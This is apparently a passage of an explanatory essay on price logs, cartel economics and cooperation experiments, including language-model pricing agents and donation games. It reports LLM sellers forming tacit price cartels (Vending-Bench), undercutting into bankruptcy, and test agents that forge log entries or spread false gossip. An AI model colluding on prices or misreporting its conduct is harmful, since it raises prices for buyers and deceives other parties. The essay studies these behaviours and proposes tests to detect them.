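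Their argument applies to cartels that divide the market, so that each firm sells only in its home region. Suppose a supplier considers invading a region where the local firm charges $8 in slow months and $12 in busy ones, and the two are equally common. Customers there buy 100 kits a month, which cost the invader $5 each. If the invader can see which kind of month it is, it can slightly undercut the local firm each time and earn about $500 a month on average. If it can't, it has to choose one price. A price just under $8 earns about $300 every month, and a price just under $12 earns about $700 in busy months only, or $350 on average. Hiding the local firm's prices reduces the gain from invading by 30%, while the punishment for invading stays the same.

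Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that more accurate information makes such a cartel harder to sustain, or at least no easier, under three main conditions. Each firm must notice any sale by a rival in its home region, must not need information from other regions to set its own price, and must know the others' costs. In one of their examples, with ten firms and demand that stays the same nine times out of ten, seeing every rival's sales instead of the industry total raises the gain from cheating by about 21%, by their formulas. They also restate the standard result for the opposite case, in which all firms observe market conditions and act only on the same public information. Better information then never reduces the profit a cartel can sustain, because its members can always agree to ignore it.

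The hospital's two suppliers serve the same buyer, so a price log would mainly help them catch each other undercutting an agreed price. If they had instead divided their customers by region, each would notice the other selling in its region even without a log. The log would then mainly show each supplier when to enter the other's region.

Secrecy can help sellers collude. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner) studies a real bidding cartel that, when it feared defection, hid the planned winning bid from the members chosen to lose. A loser that wanted to cheat then risked bidding too high and winning nothing. Hiding information from only some sellers can also harm buyers. *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023) studies a petrol market where competition weakened after one firm lost access to its rivals' detailed prices.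 The firm could no longer respond to its rivals as closely, which in effect committed it to its own prices.

*The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports that in laboratory experiments, the ability to monitor rivals was a key factor in collusion. Information about demand did not help sellers collude and sometimes reduced cooperation. Once cooperation broke down, the price wars were mostly permanent, unlike the temporary ones in Green and Porter's theory.

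### Shared ledgers and automated sellers

In 2019 the economists Lin William Cong and Zhiguo He applied the theory of collusion to blockchains. They argued that smart contracts can help new firms compete, but that the computers maintaining a shared ledger must receive information about transactions, which can help sellers collude. One remedy they discuss is to separate the parties that keep the records from those that trade.

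Sellers that use algorithms can respond to such information within seconds. Earlier experiments used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which price pays best in each situation. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that these programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. Sellers built on language models need no such training and can follow instructions in plain language, so they are more likely to be used in real markets.

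Most experiments with automated sellers give them identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) questions whether collusion would survive among the varied agents of a real market. It gives agents different levels of patience by telling them to maximise profit over different periods. In the two-supplier example, a single less patient agent can end the cartel. If rivals notice a price cut after 30 days, an agent with δ = 0.99 will stick to $10, but an agent with δ = 0.95 will undercut it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies collusion among sellers that use different language models.

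Language-model sellers can also fail in the opposite way, by undercutting each other until they go bankrupt. In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), five sellers competed for 365 simulated days. Each seller paid $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and left the market if it ran out of money. Each customer compared three randomly chosen sellers and bought from the cheapest. The table shows results from three runs per model, which is a small sample.

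| Model behind the sellers | Share of sellers that went bankrupt | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | $3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | $1.94 |

With the first two models, sellers cut prices below cost until most had failed. The survivors then charged more than three times their unit cost, although nobody had colluded.

Karten and colleagues regard the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 as healthy. But if each of the roughly 30 daily customers bought one unit, a seller with a fifth of the market would cover its overheads at a price of about $1.33, before the simulation's tax on cash. The price of $1.94 may therefore partly reflect tacit restraint. The reported results cannot distinguish this from ordinary caution about bankruptcy.

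Karten and colleagues told some sellers to keep their price above cost and not to follow competitors' price cuts. This reduced bankruptcies, but a cartel organiser would give its members much the same instruction. And when customers compared all five sellers, more than 65% of sellers went bankrupt with every model, even if all five had the instruction.

*Agent Bazaar* did not test whether a shared history makes collusion more likely. Karten and colleagues varied how many sellers each customer compared, but did not separately vary how much of their rivals' history the sellers could see. They also mention Vending-Bench Arena, a competition between agents running vending machines, where leading models formed what amounted to price cartels on their own. Sellers may or may not collude, so an operator has to test its own market with the models that trade there.

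### What to check before the log shows prices

*Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) states that competition authorities view exchanges of individual firms' costs, prices or sales as anticompetitive, because they let competitors monitor each other, whereas exchanging industry totals, perhaps through a third party, is legal. The 2010 US merger guidelines likewise describe a market as more vulnerable to coordination if rivals can promptly and confidently observe each other's important competitive moves.

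Firms can collude while sharing only totals, as the graphite cartel did. According to MIT News, firms under investigation have argued that they shared too little information to have colluded. Sugaya and Wolitzky's findings weaken that defence.

An operator can start with four questions.

A buyer needs to see the offers made to it, but sellers don't need to see each other's prices. Restricting access by role works only if the operator verifies who owns each agent. Otherwise, a seller could register a second agent as a buyer. Sellers should also have equal access, given what happened in the petrol market that Byrne and colleagues studied.

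The Danish case shows that a three-month delay can be too short when the same few firms stay in a market for years.

If the record shows only total sales and there are two sellers, each can subtract its own sales to find the other's. *Information exchange in cartels* reports that Japan's competition authority refused to let the only two producers of titanium sponge exchange even totals for this reason. With three or more sellers, a cartel member can tell that another seller took its customers, but not which one. The cartel then has to punish everyone, as in Green and Porter's model, which makes collusion less profitable but does not rule it out.

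An operator paid by the sellers could release only the information that helps them. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), a later paper by Sugaya and Wolitzky, models an intermediary that does this to maximise the sellers' joint profit. The best policy for the sellers hides some information about demand or costs, and in some conditions it raises prices above the monopoly price.

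An independent auditor should be able to see all prices, even if the sellers cannot, and look for suspicious patterns. Any of these patterns can also have an innocent cause.

| Pattern | Why it is suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prices converge upward and discounts disappear | This happened around Aarhus | Costs rose for everyone |
| Prices jump soon after publication begins | Sellers may have started to monitor each other | Demand rose or capacity ran short |
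| All prices fall sharply, then return to the old level together | Green and Porter's cartel has such price wars | A temporary slump |
| Buyers never change supplier | Stigler considered this the mark of perfect collusion | Switching is expensive |
| Sellers never make offers in each other's regions | They may have divided the market | Transport costs too much |

### Delays also protect cheats

Publishing entries late makes it harder for a cartel to catch its members, but also for honest agents to catch a cheat. Consider again the agents that exchange favours each round. An agent that stops helping keeps receiving b until the log exposes it after T rounds, so helping pays only if

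δᵀ ≥ c/b.

At T = 1, this is the familiar threshold. The condition for a cartel has the same form, with 1 − 1/n in place of c/b. The table assumes one interaction per day and δ = 0.99 for everyone.

| Arrangement | δᵀ must be at least | Longest delay it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Favours with b = 3 and c = 1 | 0.33 | 109 days |
| Cartel of two sellers | 0.50 | 68 days |
| Cartel of five sellers | 0.80 | 22 days |
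| Favours with b = 1.1 and c = 1 | 0.91 | 9 days |

A delay of 90 days would break both cartels, and it would preserve the more valuable favours but end the small ones. If δ is 0.999, so that sellers expect to stay for 1,000 days, a cartel of two survives a delay of nearly two years. A single delay for all entries therefore works poorly against established companies.

A better solution is for the log to show at once whether each party kept its agreement, but store only a commitment to the price. If the supplier bills the hospital for more than it quoted, the hospital can open the commitment to prove the overcharge, while other suppliers never see the price.

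A record that shows only conduct can still help a cartel. If the entries show who sold to whom, cartel members can see when a supplier suddenly gains a rival's customers, which probably means it has cut its price. Stigler considered such shifts the basic method of detecting price cuts. Zero-knowledge proofs of a good record would hide these shifts, but the auditor would then need separate access to the sales behind the proofs, and buyers would have to trust the auditor not to pass the sales data on to the sellers.

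## Testing cooperation with visible histories in people and language models

The calculations so far assume that agents act on what a record shows about others and care what it will show about them. Researchers have tested both assumptions in laboratory experiments since 2000, first with people and more recently with language models. In most of these experiments, participants play a donation game and rarely or never meet the same partner twice, or cannot tell when they do.

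### How much history donors need to see

In *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, Wedekind and Milinski (2000) turned Nowak and Sigmund's simulation into an experiment with 79 people. Donors saw how often a recipient had given and refused in earlier rounds, then decided whether to give money. The recipients they helped had more generous records than those they refused.

*Cooperation through Image Scoring* (2020) repeated the experiment with six groups of ten. Recipients who got money had scores 0.92 above their group's average, and those who got nothing were 0.46 below it, on a scale from −5 to 5. A second analysis of the same data confirmed the result only after leaving out 11 players who always gave or never gave, and only for scores measured against the group average. Players with good scores did not earn significantly more. The game was short, and income depended mostly on how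 often the computer made someone a recipient.

To find out how much history matters, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2005), in *Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation*, varied what donors could see. Their 192 students played 14 rounds in groups of 16 and never met the same partner twice. A donor could give the recipient $1.25 at a cost of $0.75 in half of the groups and $0.25 in the others. Donors saw one of three things:

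- nothing about the recipient,
- whether the recipient had given or refused the last time it was a donor, or
- the same fact, plus what the recipient's partner on that occasion had last done.

Only donors who saw the longest version of the history could recognise a justified refusal. When giving cost $0.75, both groups with this version gave the most, followed by both groups that saw only the last action, then both groups that saw nothing. With two groups in each condition, this ranking would occur by chance once in 90 times. When giving cost $0.25, the groups with the longest version still gave the most, but one group that saw nothing gave more than both groups that saw the last action. The added context therefore increased giving at both costs, while knowing only the last action clearly increased it only at the higher cost.

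Across the experiment, donors gave 71.1% of the time when the recipient had given at their last opportunity and 37.4% when the recipient had refused. Donors responded just as strongly to how they had been treated themselves, giving 71.0% of the time if they had received help when they were last a recipient and 32.9% if they had not. A donor who refuses a stranger after being refused help behaves much like a player in Kandori's contagion model, and a record of the stranger's good conduct does not fully prevent this.

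The students also gave a lot when they knew nothing about the recipient, even though everyone knew the game would end after 14 rounds. A log tested only on people like these could seem to work even if nobody read it, so any test needs a condition in which participants see no history.

In *Observability of Partners’ Past Play and Cooperation*, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse (2021) had participants play a prisoner's dilemma for money, with random partners and no fixed end. Seeing a partner's past play did not by itself reliably increase cooperation, although in theory it should make more cooperation possible. Kamei and colleagues estimate that some players always defected, whether or not they could see past play. The rest cooperated conditionally, playing tit-for-tat when they could not see their partner's past play and responding to it when they could.

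### What information people ask for and use

A reader of a contextual record has to consider both what an agent did and whom it affected. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews experiments on whether people do this, and the results conflict.

In 2001, Milinski and colleagues showed some donors only what a recipient had done, and others what the recipient's partners had done as well. Both groups treated defectors the same way. In 2009, Ule and colleagues offered information about the partners' actions for a small fee. Among people who cooperated conditionally, about twice as many relied on the recipient's actions alone as used both kinds of information.

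Later experiments suggest that people want context for a refusal but not for a favour. Swakman and colleagues found in 2016 that participants used context when the person in front of them had refused to help someone, and helped that person more often if the one refused had a bad record. Okada and colleagues found in 2018 that if the person had cooperated, participants cooperated too, whatever the context. A log could follow this pattern by showing an agent's recent actions first and attaching context only to refusals. This would keep the reading short, but it would not suit stern-judging, which also counts helping a bad recipient as bad.

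The 2026 study also included an experiment in which 604 people in Japan rated donors from 0 to 100 in 16 invented scenarios. Donors who refused a good recipient scored 16 points lower than donors who refused a bad one, and donors who helped a good recipient scored 4 points higher than those who helped a bad one. But the same people said they were more willing to give money to someone who had refused a good recipient than to someone who had refused a bad one. There is no clear explanation for this in the study, and no money depended on the answers. Still, whom people call good and whom they help can differ, so a test of a log should measure the help agents give, not the verdicts they state.

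### Helping in order to look good

A donor who helps someone with a good score may want to reward that person or to improve its own score. In *Social Status and Group Norms*, Seinen and Schram found that many donors respond to recipients' past behavior. According to Bolton and colleagues, however, their participants met the same partners repeatedly and believed the group was twice its real size, so some of the help may have been direct reciprocity.

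*Indirect Reciprocity and Strategic Reputation Building in an Experimental Helping Game* (Engelmann and Fischbacher, 2008) separated the two motives. Eighty students in Zurich played 80 rounds in groups of 16, with b = 15 and c = 6 points. Each player's score showed how often they had helped in their last five turns as a donor. Only half of the players had scores that others could see, and the two halves swapped after round 40. Donors with hidden scores could not improve their reputation by helping.

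When recipients had visible scores, donors whose own scores were visible helped 74% of the time, and donors whose scores were hidden helped 37% of the time. Donors with hidden scores were still selective, never helping recipients with a score of 0 or 1 and rarely helping those with a score of 2. They were willing to punish and reward strangers even though they had nothing to gain from it.

The players also learned to manage their scores. Given how others treated each score, these were the average net earnings per round:

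| Visible score (times helped in the last five turns) | Average net earnings per round, in points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 1.92 |

Players with a score of 4 earned the most in all five sessions. The most common visible score was also 4, while the most common hidden score was 0. Players who fell below 4 helped more, and players at 5 helped less, as an agent would if it read its own record and cheated as much as others tolerate.

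Twenty of the 80 players helped only while others could see their scores. Twelve of them also ignored whether the recipient deserved help. Players who responded strongly to visibility earned 19% more than their session's average, and the rest earned 22% less. Players who rewarded good recipients earned less than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that evolution would favour strategic players, who would eventually undermine the cooperation they depend on. This is again the weakness of image scoring, and their experiment did not test whether scoring that does not penalise justified refusals would remove it.

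The strategists stopped helping when reputation was about to lose its value. In the last round of each half, the rate of helping among donors with visible scores fell to 29%, close to the rate among donors with hidden scores.

### The first generations of language-model agents

Language models' training data includes writing about reciprocity and may include these experiments, so the models could cooperate more or less than students do. Vallinder and Hughes ran their evolving donation game for 10 generations, each with 12 agents playing 12 rounds. Each agent began with 10 units and alternated between donor and recipient. A donor could give any part of what it had, and the recipient received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, and the agents were not told how many rounds there would be.

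Before deciding, a donor saw a short chain of past actions. In round 4, for example, it might learn that its recipient had given 60% of its resources to a partner in round 3, that this partner had given 50% to another agent in round 2, and that that agent had given 50% in round 1. Only the first of these actions was the recipient's own, and the others provided context for it.

Each population consisted of copies of one model, and each model had five runs. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average resources rose over the generations. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several runs improved and then crashed, and with GPT-4o all five declined. In each model's best run, average donations rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o. The strategies the agents wrote for themselves changed in the same direction. One first-generation Claude agent planned an opening donation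 of 40%, and one tenth-generation agent planned 62%. For GPT-4o, the corresponding figures were 20% and 6%.

Claude's average makes its result look firmer than it is, because cooperation failed to develop in two of its five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave 44% and 47% on average, compared with 50%, 53% and 54% in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population will not develop cooperation if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are only weak evidence for this, because even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would have the two lowest figures one time in ten. Similarly, if Claude and GPT-4o were equally likely to succeed, three successes across their ten runs would all be Claude's one time in twelve.

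The measure of success also magnifies small differences in how much agents donate, because donated units double and the recipient can donate them again. The average agent finishes the 12 rounds with about 390 units if every donor gives away half of its resources, and about 13,000 if every donor gives away 90%. The share that agents donate is a better measure of cooperation.

Vallinder and Hughes then shortened the chain to one step, so donors saw only the recipient's last action. Cooperation increased less with Claude and no longer emerged with Gemini. This is consistent with the theory that a record of actions alone is not enough, but they note that donors may also learn more from a longer chain about how generous the population is. They did not use complete histories because, in their informal trials, the models could not use that much information. If current models have the same difficulty,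 a full log may help agents no more than a good summary of it.

In another version, donors could give up x units to destroy 2x units of a recipient's resources. This option helped Claude agents cooperate. They used it in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer on average. Gemini agents used it in 14.29% of encounters and ended up much poorer.

### Public gossip and newer models

Two later projects, by Ren and colleagues (2025) and by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (*Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, 2026), gave language-model agents reputation systems. Zhu, Lin and colleagues object that Ren's project included altruistic agents from the start. They also object that Vallinder and Hughes used a game of fixed length, in which selfish agents have no reason to cooperate. This second objection is weaker if the agents don't know the length.

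In Zhu and colleagues' system, the recipient publicly comments on what the donor did, in one of five tones from praise to criticism. Other agents see only these comments, which may be false. Partners never meet again, and agents value each round at 0.99 of the one before. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs, with standard errors.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
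|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% ± 2 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% ± 8 | 99% ± 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% ± 3 | 60% ± 22 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% ± 3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% ± 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% ± 24 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% ± 2 |

Public information helped every model, a clearer effect than Kamei and colleagues found in people. With it, five of the eight models cooperated at least 94% of the time. Differences between models persisted, but the averages for the other three are very uncertain. The 2024 ranking cannot be checked directly because Zhu and colleagues tested no Claude model and used a smaller version of GPT-4o. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

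The four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models (the last four in the table) followed the incentives more closely than the others. They never helped without gossip, helped often with it, and mostly refused even with gossip when the game had a known end. They also cooperated more when future rounds counted for more. Some chat models helped even when, according to game theory, they had no reason to. In these results, reasoning made models more sensitive to whether cooperation benefits them. A log would then matter most for the agents that reason best, provided they expect enough further interactions. An earlier study by Piedrahita and colleagues concluded instead that reasoning makes models less cooperative.

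Zhu and colleagues also added hostile agents. When one agent always refused to help and never commented, the others helped it less and less. When two agents always refused, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else, with most models they still earned less than the honest agents, partly because the honest agents compared the comments with their own experience. Signed entries would make such lies easier to catch.

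Replacing the comments with a 1 or 0 reduced cooperation sharply, unless the agents knew that 1 meant good and 0 meant bad. Even then, several models did worse than with full comments. An operator who reduces a record to a flag, for privacy or to hide the date of a default, should therefore check that the agents know what the flag means.

The reported scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor in these runs, which left little time for errors to accumulate.

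### A test for a proposed log

An operator can combine these designs to test whether its own log helps agents cooperate. The agents play a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, in which they can only help or refuse. They never meet the same partner twice, and after each round the game continues with a fixed probability that they know, so they can't plan for a last round. The operator then compares four versions.

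| Version | What a donor sees about the recipient |
|---|---|
| No history | Only the request |
| Last action | Whether the recipient helped or refused in its last turn as donor |
| Contextual record | The same, plus the standing of the partner it helped or refused |
| Full log | Every signed entry, for every agent |

The full log needs two variants. In one, the models read the raw entries, and in the other, a program first computes each agent's standing. If only the second works, the log is sound but the models cannot interpret it. A useful addition, taken from Engelmann and Fischbacher, is to hide the records of half the agents and swap the halves midway. If agents help just as much while their records are hidden, the log is not the reason they help.

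For each version, the operator adds one difficulty at a time:

- **Errors.** A small share of intended favours fail, and the log files some entries wrongly.
- **A forger.** One agent never helps but posts entries claiming that it did, countersigned by partners it has invented. A second agent behaves the same way without forging. The difference in the help they receive is what forgery is worth under this log, and it should be close to zero.
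- **Constant defectors.** One agent in ten always refuses.
- **Mixed models.** Agents built on different models play together in several proportions. Since models disagree about whether refusing an offender is acceptable, two models that each cooperate well alone may not do so together.

Three measurements are enough to compare the versions. *Cooperation* is the share of requests from agents in good standing that receive help. Counting all requests would lower a log's score when it helps agents refuse defectors. To measure *recovery time*, the operator forces a fifth of the agents to refuse requests in one round, then counts the rounds until cooperation returns to within five percentage points of its earlier level. To measure *wrongful exclusion*, the operator adds a few simple programs that always follow the standing norm and refuse only partners with bad records, then calculates the share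 of these programs' requests that other agents deliberately refuse.

The runs have to be long enough for errors to compound. Suppose every agent means well, donors and recipients alternate, and a share e of intended favours fail. If donors refuse anyone whose last action was a refusal, each failure leads to another refusal, and the share of favours that succeed in round t is (1 − e)ᵗ. If they instead apply the simple standing norm to a contextual record, the share settles at (1 − e)/(1 + e).

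| Share of favours that fail by accident | Record | Successful favours in round 12 | In round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | last action | 78% | 13% |
| 2% | contextual | 96% | 96% |
| 5% | last action | 54% | 1% |
| 5% | contextual | 90% | 90% |

With a 2% error rate, the results of a log that shows only the last action still look tolerable after 12 rounds. After 100 rounds, nearly everyone has been excluded, although nobody has deliberately done anything wrong. Simple programs that follow these rules should reproduce the table. If language models do much worse with the same log, the problem is how they read it.

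### How many runs are enough

The agents in one population influence each other, so a thousand decisions within a single run count as one observation of whether cooperation takes hold. With five runs per version, an operator can detect only very large effects.

The results of Zhu and colleagues give an idea of the variation to expect. The standard error of an average over five runs, multiplied by √5, is the standard deviation s between runs. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with gossip, s is about 0.49. This is almost as high as it can be and suggests that most runs ended with either nearly full cooperation or almost none. For Kimi-K2-Instruct, s is about 0.36. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two versions, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

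15.7 · s²/d²

runs.

| Difference in cooperation to detect | Runs per version, s = 0.49 | Runs per version, s = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percentage points | 24 | 13 |
| 20 percentage points | 95 | 51 |
| 10 percentage points | 380 | 201 |

About 100 runs per version is therefore a reasonable target for a model whose runs vary this much. Vallinder and Hughes paid $10.21 per run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $0.09 with Gemini 1.5 Flash. At the higher price, 95 runs of each of the four versions would cost about $3,900, and longer games and full logs would add to that. Testing every version with every difficulty and mix of models would cost many times more. It would be cheaper to compare the four versions without difficulties first, then test only the best two with the difficulties and mixes of models.

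Fewer runs can also be enough if each version starts from the same agents, with the same written strategies and the same sequence of partners. If early generosity decides the outcome, as Vallinder and Hughes suspect, runs matched in this way will tend to have similar results. With a correlation of 0.5 between matched runs, each version would need 48 runs instead of 95.

Since a run tends either to succeed or to collapse, the operator should report how many runs failed as well as the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in three of five runs, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Even if all five runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%. The operator would need 59 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in twenty would collapse. The results apply only to the models and prompts tested, so the operator has to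 repeat the main comparison whenever a widely used agent moves to a new model.
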